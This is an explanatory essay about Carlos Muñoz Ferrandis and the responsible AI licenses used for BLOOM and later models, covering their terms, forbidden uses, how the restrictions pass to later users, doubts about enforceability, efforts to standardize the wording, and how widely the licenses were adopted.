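# Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis on responsible AI licenses and the governance of open models

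## Who Muñoz Ferrandis is and why BLOOM got its own license

Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis is a Spanish lawyer who helped write the responsible AI licenses, a family of legal terms for releasing AI models. The open ones, called OpenRAILs, let anyone download a model, change it, sell products built on it and pass it on, all for free. They also forbid certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must forbid those uses too. BigScience, a volunteer research project, wrote the first such license for BLOOM, its large language model (a system that learns from text to produce text). The license is dated 19 May 2022, and BigScience released BLOOM that July. Muñoz Ferrandis co-led the project's legal and ethical group. He shares credit for the licenses with many BigScience participants, and with Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee of the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that had been promoting the idea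 since 2019.

He came to AI from intellectual property and competition law. His doctoral research, at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, dealt with how open source software and technical standards affect each other, mainly in telecoms. In *AI and Open Innovation*, a Zeta Alpha interview from before BLOOM's release, he traced his interest in AI to large technology firms' strategic use of open source licenses. A firm gives away a core tool, such as the machine learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. Developers adopt it and come to depend on it, and the firm earns its money in a neighboring market. He summarized this strategy as "you open, attract, control, and when needed, close." He had written a paper on it with Marta Duque Lizarralde in January 2022, under the heading of platform leadership. Someone who has studied licenses this way is unlikely to see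 a free release as neutral, and could easily move from the idea that firms steer a market through their release terms to the idea that a research community can steer conduct the same way.

He joined BigScience while a doctoral researcher and then became tech and regulatory affairs counsel at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. According to AI4Media's *Legal approach to AI Licensing Dynamics* (2022), he also ran the licensing work at BigCode, a successor project on models that write code, and had advised the OECD, whose network of AI experts he belongs to. He is now co-founder and chief operating officer of Alinia AI, which was founded in Spain in 2024 and is listed at the trade fair 4YFN as selling a "safety & compliance layer" for generative AI.

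### Licenses, contracts and weights

Copyright lets the maker of a work stop others from copying or adapting it. In a license, the rights holder (the licensor) permits someone else (the licensee) to do these things on stated conditions. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that some ordinary software licenses restrict use, for example by allowing internal use only, or use only in certain countries.

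A license can bind people in two ways. One is as a copyright permission, which sets limits on copying the work. Anyone who copies it outside those limits infringes, whether or not they agreed to anything. But the license can restrict only acts that need permission. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this point in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, the transcript of an October 2022 panel that also included Muñoz Ferrandis. When people ask Walsh why she does not license her own creative work on terms that bar fascists, she answers that a fascist who used the work for a completely new message would probably be making fair use of it, which US law allows without a license.

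A contract can cover conduct that copyright does not reach, but it generally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone on the panel also said that a person who holds the only copy of a data set can require every user to sign a contract with whatever terms the holder likes. The data can then no longer be shared freely from one person to another.

Contractor and colleagues treat a license as a kind of contract that can be enforced by suing for breach or for infringement. Different people may have the right to bring each suit. By default, the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, as the blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) explains. A party to the agreement can normally sue for breach, and sometimes an outsider can too if the contract was meant to benefit them. The post gives the example of a suit, under way in January 2023, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy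 argued that buying Vizio's televisions entitled it to enforce the GNU GPL, a common free software license, against the company. The question of who can sue also arises when a model passes through several developers before it reaches a user, since the first licensor and the last user may never have dealt with each other.

A developer who releases a model mostly shares its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Copyright in the source code that programmers write is well established, but nobody wrote the weights, and it is unclear whether copyright covers them. Reading the weights also reveals very little about what the model will do. Contractor and colleagues note that engineers can debug ordinary software systematically and test it thoroughly, whereas an AI model's behavior depends on its training data and on how the training went, so its makers cannot be certain how it will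 respond to a new situation.

Open source licenses were developed for code, and on principle they do not restrict how it is used. The free software movement defined four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose (known as "freedom zero"), to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. Stefano Maffulli, who chaired the panel as head of the Open Source Initiative, said that the early free software authors knew their programs could end up in weapons but decided that restrictions would slow computer science down and achieve very little. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition applies the same principle to licenses, which must allow free redistribution and modification and may not discriminate against persons, groups, or fields of endeavor.

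That last criterion rules out even mild moral conditions. The license for JSON, a widely used data format, is otherwise permissive but adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues observe that this clause violates the Open Source Definition and would be hard to enforce, since most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil.

### The choice before BigScience

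In *Responsible AI licenses*, an article for the OECD, Contractor describes BigScience as a one-year research initiative that Hugging Face led from 2021 with support from the French public research bodies GENCI and CNRS, among others. Several hundred volunteers took part, and they trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters (weights) and works in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience released it on 12 July 2022.

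The project had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. In the preamble to the BLOOM license, BigScience (2022) complained that only a few companies and institutions could develop large language models. Muñoz Ferrandis told the panel that releasing the finished model was only half of what BigScience meant by openness. The other half was opening up the process, from choosing the data to training, so that outsiders could learn to build and govern such models.

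Withholding models was the established response to fears of misuse. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive text at scale, and it offered its successor, GPT-3, only through its own online service. Contractor and colleagues presented licensing as a less extreme option for developers who wanted to release their work but limit how people used it.

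The other established option was a standard open source license. Muñoz Ferrandis told the panel that Apache 2.0, a permissive open source license, was the most common license for models on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had just released its speech recognition model Whisper under the equally permissive MIT license. He objected to the message that choosing such a license sends. In *Responsible AI Licenses*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) asks the reader to imagine releasing a model while worrying about what people will do with it. He argues that a developer who then picks an open source license is telling those people that they can do whatever they want and that the developer doesn't care. He admits that this is close to caricature.

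BigScience kept an open source license, Apache 2.0, for the resources used to develop the model, and wrote new terms only for the model itself.

### His reasons for a third option

Muñoz Ferrandis told the Open Source Initiative panel that a company selling a closed AI product has tuned it for a particular job, and that selling it for that job implicitly restricts its use. Someone who releases a general model gives up that limit and can't predict how people will use the model, he argued: "I really don't know how the users are going to use" it. Contractor and colleagues had made a similar point, noting that developers can train much the same model design to recognize faces, find cancer in a mammogram, or classify buildings and people seen from an unmanned vehicle.

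This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for a list of forbidden uses, because a licensor who cannot foresee everything people will do cannot list it all in advance. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* concedes that the restrictions do not cover every harmful use. Free software developers could not foresee their users' purposes either, but they concluded that licenses should not restrict use. A list can still name the harms that the licensor already foresees. BigScience based part of its list on the limitations recorded in BLOOM's model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and weaknesses.

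His other argument is that BigScience had adopted an ethical charter and its members wanted release terms that agreed with it. "We had to fill the gap," he told the panel, because neither the Open Source Initiative nor Creative Commons nor anyone else offered such a license. In 2022 he went further, telling Analytics India Magazine that an open source license was "not possible" for BLOOM in view of its potential uses. The law did not prevent one, but he describes a community that could not reconcile its written values with a license that permits everything. He had already told Zeta Alpha that an open source model with no limits on use could go into a digital weapon or an addictive chatbot for children. BigScience's own entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, argues more generally that calling a license "open" does not make the use of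 the material responsible, and that a license can serve both openness and responsible use, although the two may cause friction.

The second argument seems sounder, and it is also more modest. It assumes only that the people who made a model may attach their values to it, and doesn't require AI to differ in kind from earlier software. It leaves open whether a license is the right place for those values.

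Another reason for the license was that BigScience had a model to release in 2022, and Muñoz Ferrandis expected regulation to take about three more years.

Maffulli pressed him on whether researchers who restrict their models had considered that they might be slowing science down out of fear of misuse. Muñoz Ferrandis replied by talking about the European Union's draft AI law and the incentives it might give companies to adopt use restrictions. He didn't answer Maffulli's question or address the old case for freedom zero that day.

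### What came before, and what BigScience added

The gap he describes was narrower than it sounds. The RAIL Initiative's home page, *Responsible AI Licenses*, defines a RAIL as a license with clauses that restrict what people may do with an AI technology. Contractor dates the group to 2019. The proposal by Contractor and colleagues first circulated as a preprint in 2020 and appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2022. Muñoz Ferrandis was not among its eight authors, who included Lee, researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Northwestern University, and a lawyer from the firm K&L Gates.

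They began with the complaint that companies and institutions had published dozens of ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce. But a license gives the licensor a right to sue, and large organizations check license terms before they use a tool, so a restriction may have some effect even if no case ever reaches court. To show that the idea was practical, they turned existing documents into license clauses, including the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, a statement of principles. One of its principles is that people should know when an AI system has made a decision affecting them, and the matching clause requires the licensee to tell them.

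The other source was a set of factsheets that IBM had published on five of its models. The clauses based on these guard more against the models' limitations than against malicious use. IBM had trained a weather forecaster on data from the northeastern United States, and it did very badly elsewhere, so the sample clause forbids forecasts for any other region. Another clause forbids using an image captioning model to describe scenes to visually impaired people, because a wrong caption could put them in danger. In BLOOM's license, BigScience likewise restricted some uses on ethical or legal grounds and others because the model was not good enough for them.

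The paper left license terms other than the use restrictions to the licensor. A RAIL can be proprietary or limited to research. Meta's terms for OPT, a language model also released in 2022, were limited to research. BigScience combined the use restrictions with a broad grant of rights, similar to that of Apache 2.0, which covers commercial use and redistribution. It also had a very large model to release under its license, whereas the paper offered sample clauses. The RAIL Initiative calls the result the first open license written specifically for a machine learning model.

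In the discussion thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite, a member of the BigScience organization, described the BLOOM license as the product of several conversations among many participants about how to combine openness with responsibility. In August 2022, BigScience and the RAIL Initiative adapted the license into the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can apply to any model. The RAIL Initiative's announcement, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, lists Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor as contacts and acknowledges Lee for the license.

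## What the license permits, forbids and passes on

The BigScience OpenRAIL-M of 18 August 2022, as published by the RAIL Initiative, has four pages of terms and a one-page list of forbidden uses, Attachment A. Its permissions follow open source practice closely. Each contributor to the model gives the licensee a worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free copyright license to copy, change, sublicense and share the model. Each contributor also grants a patent license, like the one in Apache 2.0, for patents that the contributor's work on the model would otherwise infringe. A licensee who sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a patent loses the patent license. Both grants extend to the accompanying code and documentation, which carry no use restrictions. The licensee gets no rights in the training data.

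BigScience defined a derivative broadly. Modified copies count, including those fine-tuned (trained further) on new examples. So does any other model built by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal computations or output to make the new model perform similarly. Suppose a developer has BLOOM write a million answers and then trains a small model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The small model is a derivative, and the restrictions apply to it, even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights. Under a narrower definition, a developer could avoid the restrictions with some extra training.

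The license is less strict about ordinary output. The licensor claims no rights in what users generate, so a publisher can sell a story generated with BLOOM without owing BigScience anything. But users are responsible for their output and may not use it in ways the license forbids.

### The forbidden uses

Paragraph 5 allows any lawful use that Attachment A doesn't restrict. The attachment lists thirteen restrictions. One forbids any use that breaks the law. Four concern harm to people: exploiting minors, spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, generating personal information that could be used to harm someone, and using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others." Under two others, users must disclose that content is machine-generated and may not impersonate people without consent.

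Another four items forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination on legally protected grounds, discrimination or harm based on social behavior or predicted personality, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as its members' age or mental condition. The final two items rule out most work in whole professional fields. One bars using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation," and the other bars using it to generate information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum.

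The items differ in what counts as a breach. Spreading a falsehood is a breach only if the purpose is to harm others. A use that has a discriminatory effect is a breach, whatever the user intended. Giving medical advice is a breach even if the advice is correct and a doctor has checked it.

The RAIL Initiative described the changes from the BLOOM RAIL as minor, and most of them are. The drafters removed the references to BLOOM and widened "information" to "information and/or content" so that the list clearly covers images. The change to the impersonation rule is more substantive, because the BLOOM license forbids all impersonation and the OpenRAIL-M allows it with the person's consent. A singer can therefore authorize a synthetic version of her voice. The licensor has also changed from the participants of BigScience to whoever releases the model.

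The licensor's identity matters when the list forbids a harmless use. A hospital researcher who wants a model to interpret old test results for a study would breach the medical item. The RAIL Initiative advises such a user to contact the licensor, who can assess the case and may authorize that specific use. The license sets no procedure, criteria or deadline for this. This arrangement works if the licensor is a company with a legal department, but BLOOM's licensor is a large group of volunteers, and it isn't obvious who among them could authorize an exception.

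### How the restrictions travel

The pass-down clause, paragraph 4(a), requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs its use or distribution, and to notify recipients that the restrictions apply. Sharing includes offering the model as an online service, so the clause applies even when the provider keeps the weights on its own servers.

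In the OECD article, Contractor gives the example of a company that fine-tunes BLOOM and sells the result as a commercial chatbot. The chatbot is a derivative, so the company can write its own terms of sale but must include the use restrictions in them. It also has to give recipients a copy of the original license, keep the copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files it changed. In its explanation of the license, the RAIL Initiative calls the use restrictions the "sole conditions" on redistribution, which leaves out these other requirements.

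The company doesn't have to pass on anything else. It can charge a monthly fee, keep its fine-tuned weights secret, and forbid customers to copy or modify the model. If a pharmacy chain buys the chatbot for its website, the chain has to tell visitors that a machine writes the replies, and it may not let the chatbot advise them on their medicines. But it receives none of the freedoms that BigScience gave the company.

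This is the main difference from copyleft, although Contractor calls the clauses "copyleft-style." A copyleft license such as the GNU GPL lets people change a program and share their version if they use the same license and provide the source code, so each recipient can do whatever the first one could. The OpenRAIL uses the same mechanism to pass on only the prohibitions. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, criticized RAILs on this ground in April 2026, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Its licensing manager objected, accurately, that RAILs don't require developers to release source code or training inputs, and recommended strong copyleft instead. But BigScience wanted companies to be able to build closed products on its model, and a duty to publish their versions would have put many of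 them off.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) points out that the chatbot company must make the restrictions enforceable but has no clear duty to enforce them. Under paragraph 5, the company also "shall require" its users to comply, but Mitchell could argue either way whether that means calling out violators, threatening to sue them, or actually suing. The paragraph doesn't require users to "agree" to the restrictions, which is the word that reliably signals a contract to lawyers. Mitchell thinks a stronger license would oblige downstream developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations back up the chain.

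### Names and variants

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was open, because they couldn't tell from the term "RAIL". Contractor, Muñoz Ferrandis, Lee and Daniel McDuff responded with a naming convention in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. Under it, a license with use restrictions is a RAIL only if it requires everyone downstream to impose at least the same restrictions. The prefix "Open" marks a RAIL that is also free of charge and lets licensees choose their other terms. Letters at the end show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code, always in that order. A research-only license that restricts the use of both a model and its source code would be a RAIL-MS.

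A user cannot tell from the name which uses a license forbids, and the lists of forbidden uses soon diverged. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed BigScience's by four days. Its terms are nearly identical, but its list of eleven items omits the duty to disclose machine-generated content and the ban on impersonation, which are arguably the most relevant to a program that can produce convincing pictures of real people.

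BigCode's license for its code-writing model StarCoder changed much more. It added a ban on generating malware and narrowed several other restrictions, often by making them depend on intent. BigCode lists thirteen co-authors for the license, with Muñoz Ferrandis first.

| | BigScience | CreativeML | BigCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the list | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Undisclosed machine-generated content | Forbidden | Not listed | Forbidden in public contexts |
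| Impersonation | Forbidden without consent | Not listed | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended or if it is the effect | Same as BigScience | Forbidden if intended |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | No generating information for these purposes | Same as BigScience | No fully automated decisions |
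| Malware | Not listed | Not listed | Forbidden |
| Restrictions to pass on | The same ones | The same ones | The same, or similar ones with the same purpose |
| Duty to use the latest version | Yes | Yes | No |

The change on discrimination affects, for example, a hiring tool that unintentionally turns away older applicants because of patterns in its training data. The tool breaches BigScience's list if age is a legally protected characteristic. BigCode's specific ban on discrimination doesn't cover it, so the tool is in breach only if it falls under another item, such as the general ban on unlawful use.

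BigCode also loosened the pass-down clause because companies had trouble with it. According to *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, corporate lawyers found it hard to match the fixed list with restrictions already in their contracts, and some companies would have had to rewrite those contracts. A BigCode task force tested the clauses against real commercial agreements. The final version lets a company use its own wording, and BigCode accepts restrictions placed in product documentation if the contract obliges customers to follow it. This makes the license easier to adopt, but someone now has to judge whether a paraphrase achieves the same purpose, and a list that several companies have paraphrased in turn may no longer closely match the original.

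The license now also requires anyone who shares StarCoder to pass on its model card, and anyone who shares a modified version to document the changes to at least the same standard.

### Objections to the drafting

Luis Villa, an open source lawyer and one of BigCode's co-authors, had earlier reviewed the RAIL licenses in an article that the software company Sonar now hosts. He expected the licenses to matter a great deal and found several faults in them.

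Paragraph 7 of the BigScience license troubled Villa most. It lets the licensor remotely restrict use of the model if someone violates the license, update the model electronically, and modify its output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Villa called this in some ways "the most radical clause in the license," because it gives an outsider control over systems a business is running, which many companies would mind more than the ethical restrictions. The license also doesn't determine who prevails if a company adds a feature to its copy and the licensor's next update deliberately blocks it.

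Later drafters seem to have accepted the criticism. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated 24 November, dropped both the power to update the model and the duty to use the latest version, and BigCode did the same. Both kept the right to restrict use remotely, but that right has little force when people can download the model. A licensor can revoke a user's access key to a model it hosts, but this doesn't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy. BigCode acknowledges that StarCoder contains no mechanism for restricting use remotely.

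Vagueness has been harder to fix. Villa notes that the criminal and product liability laws on these subjects typically run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more pages of case law interpreting them. Reducing them to a single page makes the prohibitions both too broad and too narrow. For example, a ban on disparagement could cover an honest negative review of a restaurant. BigCode limited that item to intentional acts, but the reviewer's criticism is intentional. BigCode also defined harm, but the definition includes financial and reputational damage and is expressly open-ended.

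Villa also worried that each version of the list might amount to a separate license, leaving developers unsure whether they could combine models under different lists. BigCode's redraft made this problem worse. A developer who merges a model under BigScience's terms with one under BigCode's can't use the result for medical advice, even to supplement a doctor's, and must also observe the malware ban.

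### The case for standard wording

Muñoz Ferrandis and eleven co-authors collected 77 clauses from seven licenses for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The licenses included BigScience's, an early version of BigCode's, Meta's Llama 2 license and a license for robotics software. Two members of the team independently labeled the uses that each clause restricts, and the team merged the clauses into 22 types. Nearly all the licenses cover discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, and most cover privacy. They differ more on health and military use, and BigScience's list doesn't mention military use.

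The paper is good evidence that licensors have similar concerns, but weaker evidence that their clauses mean the same thing, because it merges clauses into types and so hides differences in wording. For instance, its medical type makes exceptions for research with independent oversight and for use under a medical professional's supervision. The paper marks BigScience's license as containing this type of clause, but BigScience's ban has no exceptions.

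McDuff and colleagues conclude that a mixed model will most likely have to comply with the stricter restrictions. They add that a developer whose project depends on GPL code may not be able to use an OpenRAIL at all. As a remedy, they propose "standardized customization," a common core of clauses in fixed wording with optional extras for particular fields. They also interviewed four developers who had released work under responsible AI licenses. One said that licensing was "not our expertise," and interviewees thought a template or a form with boxes to tick would be easier. The sample is small and favorable to such licenses, since all four had already chosen them, but their difficulty is plausible because few AI developers have a lawyer at hand.

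The RAIL Initiative launched its license generator in March 2024. Benjamin, Cambo and colleagues, in *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, describe how a user picks a license type, then what to license, and any additional restrictions. They don't credit Muñoz Ferrandis. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, report that the generator includes 10 mandatory clauses in every license and offers 15 optional ones. By 16 May 2025 people had used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type was the research-only license, so many of the people who wanted use restrictions did not want the open terms of an OpenRAIL license.

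The generator's fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 different lists, so it does not by itself keep the number of lists from growing. It does fix the wording and give each license a unique identifier, so that software could compare two licenses clause by clause. Benjamin and colleagues present such compatibility checkers as a future project. Outside the generator, wording still varies a good deal. McDuff and colleagues compared well-known licenses in 2025 and found some almost identical, but in general they found only that most shared at least 10% of their two-word sequences with at least one other.

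The RAIL Initiative was already working on a formal standard in 2022 with the standards arm of IEEE, the engineering association. IEEE approved it as standard 2840 on 12 November 2024 (IEEE, 2024), published the 19-page text on 2 May 2025, and lists it as active (IEEE, 2025). Like the generator, the standard specifies clauses that every compliant license must include and lets licensors add others. Compliance is voluntary, and models already released under the BigScience or CreativeML terms keep their original lists of restrictions.

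## How the restrictions are meant to take effect, and whether they do

Muñoz Ferrandis relies on three things to make the use restrictions effective: licensors can sue people who break them, the prospect of a lawsuit can deter others, and developers can come to see the restrictions as part of decent conduct. He spends most of his May 2023 column on the third, and it shapes how he answers critics of the first two.

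### Licenses as carriers of norms

In the column, Muñoz Ferrandis calls open licenses "social institutions" that set a community's norms and carry a message from the licensor. The GPL's message is that people should give their improvements back to the community, while the MIT license's is that they need only keep the copyright notice and the license text. He argues that most people in the industry understand and respect these messages, whatever the exact legal terms.

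He expects OpenRAILs to work in the same way. The pass-down clause carries the restrictions from one developer to the next, and he thinks users will eventually know which values they have to respect when a model comes with such a license. He wants a licensor's concerns about a particular model to travel with it, but he doesn't want everyone to adopt the same values.

Muñoz Ferrandis calls the result "decentralized control." A company that passes on a model becomes a licensor, so it can act against its own customers if they break the restrictions. This has practical appeal because BigScience's volunteers could never watch everyone who uses BLOOM, but a company that sells a BLOOM chatbot at least knows who its customers are. He adds that each licensor will act according to its interest and capacity. "Enforcement is not a duty," he writes, but an ability that developers give up when they choose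 an open source license.

Few of these licensors have much reason to enforce the restrictions. A company that acts against a paying customer loses revenue. A programmer who enforces the GPL may get source code in return, but a ban on harassment usually benefits someone who is not a party to the license.

### Who could sue, and over what

Mitchell works through a case of this kind, in which BigScience releases a model, a company called OtherCorp improves it, and someone uses OtherCorp's version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell, who had studied the text closely, doesn't know whether the victim or BigScience can sue the harasser, whether OtherCorp has to sue, or whether BigScience can sue OtherCorp if OtherCorp does nothing.

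OtherCorp probably has the simplest claim, if the harasser agreed to its terms. Mitchell would have to persuade a court that the contract was meant to benefit people in his position, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy argued against Vizio. A future version could settle this by stating that people harmed by a misuse may enforce the restrictions. Luis Villa suggests something similar in the article that Sonar hosts, and cites the Cryptographic Autonomy License as a precedent for third-party enforcement.

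BigScience may have no contract with the harasser, and would then have to sue for copyright infringement. That can work for ordinary software. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Milan court ruling that a company that breaks the terms of one open source license loses the license retroactively, so its commercial distribution becomes infringement. But the claim requires a copyright, and Villa doubts that one exists in a trained model. No person can read the weights, which makes them more like data than creative expression. If someone sued Villa for breaking a RAIL, his first defense would probably be that he didn't need a license.

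Even a valid copyright would not let a licensor restrict every use, because fair use needs no permission, as Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had reminded the Open Source Initiative panel. Kat Walsh, the general counsel of Creative Commons, which publishes widely used licenses for creative works, gave the panel an example. Companies had trained facial recognition systems on photographs from Flickr, and critics asked whether Creative Commons could have prevented it. Creative Commons' analysis, done with a scholar at Georgetown, found a very strong case for fair use, so a restriction in the license would probably not have stopped many of these uses, at least in the United States.

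The fullest legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They conclude that copyright mostly doesn't cover a model's weights or output, so it is unclear whether its creator has anything to license.

Contract law may not fill the gap, because in many cases the creator will have no valid contract with the person it wants to sue. Even a valid contract could fail in the United States, where contract law is mostly state law and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state claims that are in effect copyright claims. A court could therefore refuse to enforce a contract that limits what people do with uncopyrightable weights. In the 2024 preprint of the article, Henderson and Lemley judged that many open-weight licenses with responsible-use terms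 are "probably unenforceable." Preemption is a US doctrine, so a court in Spain or France might decide differently, but the doubt about copyright in weights is harder to avoid. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, still describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions."

Henderson and Lemley think that enforceable terms would discourage good-faith research and let companies create something like a copyright where the law provides none. They accept that without them developers would have fewer tools against misuse, and they want statutes to separate good uses from bad. Public lawyers in California relied on a statute, the state's unfair competition law, when they sued in August 2024. Their complaint described how people had modified open models to make intimate images of others without consent.

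At the time of the 2025 article, some companies had suspended users' accounts, but no model creator had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms. The lack of cases is weak evidence about whether the terms would hold up in court, since creators may expect to lose or may rarely have found a violator worth suing.

### Deterrence

In its announcement of the OpenRAIL-M, the RAIL Initiative describes the restrictions as a deterrent even if nobody actively enforces them, because "there is always an enforcement potential." It also warns licensors that the restrictions alone might not be enough.

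The threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the suit might fail. A company's lawyer who reads that a license forbids medical advice has to consider the cost of a dispute, even one the company would win. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well. But it depends on people reading the terms, and on someone being able to find them and hold them to account. Suing an online harasser means paying lawyers and might produce little more than a promise to stop.

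Villa makes the same distinction between kinds of user. He expects the medical restriction to have some effect because hospitals, makers of medical devices and national health systems have large compliance teams. He expects the ban on harassment to have no effect, because serial harassers don't read license agreements. Kit Walsh similarly said on the panel that people who want to "mess with democracy" may not care whether they also infringe a copyright. Villa suggests drafting separate terms for the two groups, or leaving criminal law to deal with criminals.

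If Villa is right, the restrictions work best on users who are already careful. They will deter some harmless work, such as the hospital researcher's study of old test results, while the people targeted by most of the restrictions carry on.

Muñoz Ferrandis conceded much of this in October 2022. He told the panel that interpreting and enforcing the restrictions was a challenge, and that putting them in an open license would "of course not" give complete control over everyone downstream. But if they put off some potential misusers, or allow enforcement in specific cases, he said, then "we are winning some very minimal percentage of misuses." This position is reasonable, and hard to refute because it claims so little. But such a small gain justifies the license only if the drawbacks are also small, and he didn't estimate them.

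### Do people learn norms from licenses?

Kat Walsh told the panel that she had once thought copyright licenses could build social norms but had since become skeptical. She said many people who care about a community's norms have never read its licenses and instead learn the norms from what other people do. Creative Commons therefore keeps some norms out of its licenses. For material it considers uncopyrightable, such as many data sets, it encourages people to waive any rights they may have. It separately tells researchers to name the source of their data, because good scholarship requires it.

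Her view has some support in the terms that AI companies set for their own services. Newman and Sawicki (2026) write in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few users read these terms and even fewer understand their legal implications.

Muñoz Ferrandis replied later in the discussion that developers don't think about whether copyright applies. "A model developer consumes a license as a carrier, as a social institution," he said. He said they pick a license for its message, and that he had seen people release data sets under version 3 of the GPL, which is a software license. The example suggests that developers choose licenses without much legal analysis, and also that some of them haven't read the licenses they chose, which was Kat Walsh's point.

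They may both be right about the GPL and MIT licenses, whose messages are short enough to learn by word of mouth. An OpenRAIL is harder to learn this way because people can't tell from its name which uses it forbids. A norm of general care could still spread by word of mouth, but the particular restrictions probably can't unless people read them.

### More models, smaller share

The restrictions can become a norm only if developers use the licenses, and adoption grew quickly at first. In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 model repositories (project pages) under RAIL licenses on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then RAILs accounted for 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had a license, second only to Apache.

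Not all of these developers chose a RAIL freely. Image generators were the most common type of model under such licenses, which the paper attributes to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who shared a modified version of Stable Diffusion had to apply the same restrictions to it. RAILs were also less prominent by downloads than by number of models, ranking fourth in downloads behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

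McDuff and colleagues gave the next count in their 2025 paper. In May 2025, almost 650,000 models on Hugging Face had licenses. Of these, 12.1% had licenses with use restrictions and 61.5% had open source licenses. The number of models with restrictions had grown to about 79,000 since the previous count, but their share had halved.

The two counts are not quite comparable. The 2025 figure covers every license with use restrictions, including those for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, whereas the 2024 figure left out 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 license. Adding them raises the January 2024 total to about 45,300, or 26.0% of licensed models. The number of models with use restrictions then grew by about three-quarters in 16 months, while the number of licensed models almost quadrupled. Only about 7% of the roughly 476,000 licensed models Hugging Face gained in that time had use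 restrictions. McDuff and colleagues write of "increasing adoption," and the number of models with use restrictions did increase, but their share of licensed models fell.

The evidence from downloads is less certain. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Models with an acceptable use policy received 14.5% of the sample's downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. But in their discussion they list licenses with conditions on use among those that increased, so it would be unwise to rely on the trend.

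Some well-known developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. According to the 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion moved from a license with use restrictions to an open source license and then back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1, its reasoning model, under the MIT license. The makers of Dolma, a large set of training text, dropped its use restrictions, which allowed them to use Apache 2.0 for the OLMo models trained on it. Microsoft took a middle course with its Phi models, using an open source license and asking users in separate guidance to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. This is similar to how Creative Commons handles norms.

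### Whether the restrictions reach the next user

If the pass-down clause works, a model's restrictions should remain after several developers have modified it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares the license labels of parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The label changed in 15% of 320,065 cases, usually to a more permissive license. Derivatives of Gemma models, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The researchers suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

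The figure covers all licenses, and the pattern for OpenRAILs is mixed. Laufer and colleagues ranked the Stable Diffusion licenses among those that developers tend to leave, and the general "openrail" label among those they tend to adopt. Developers may use their own terms if they keep the restrictions, so a changed label isn't always a breach, but a bare Apache or MIT license doesn't include those restrictions.

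Developers carry over far fewer license labels from models to applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Only 0.4% of projects using models with a license written for machine learning, such as an OpenRAIL or Llama license, had a license of that kind themselves. Under the researchers' own compatibility rules, 35.5% of all links between models and projects were violations, compared with 3.2% under the European Commission's rules, which don't account for AI-specific licenses.

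Jewitt and colleagues (2026) used a different sample and found that 4.2% of such labels survived this step. The share was lower for BigCode's StarCoder. Of 321 applications that used it and had a known license, 314 had dropped the label.

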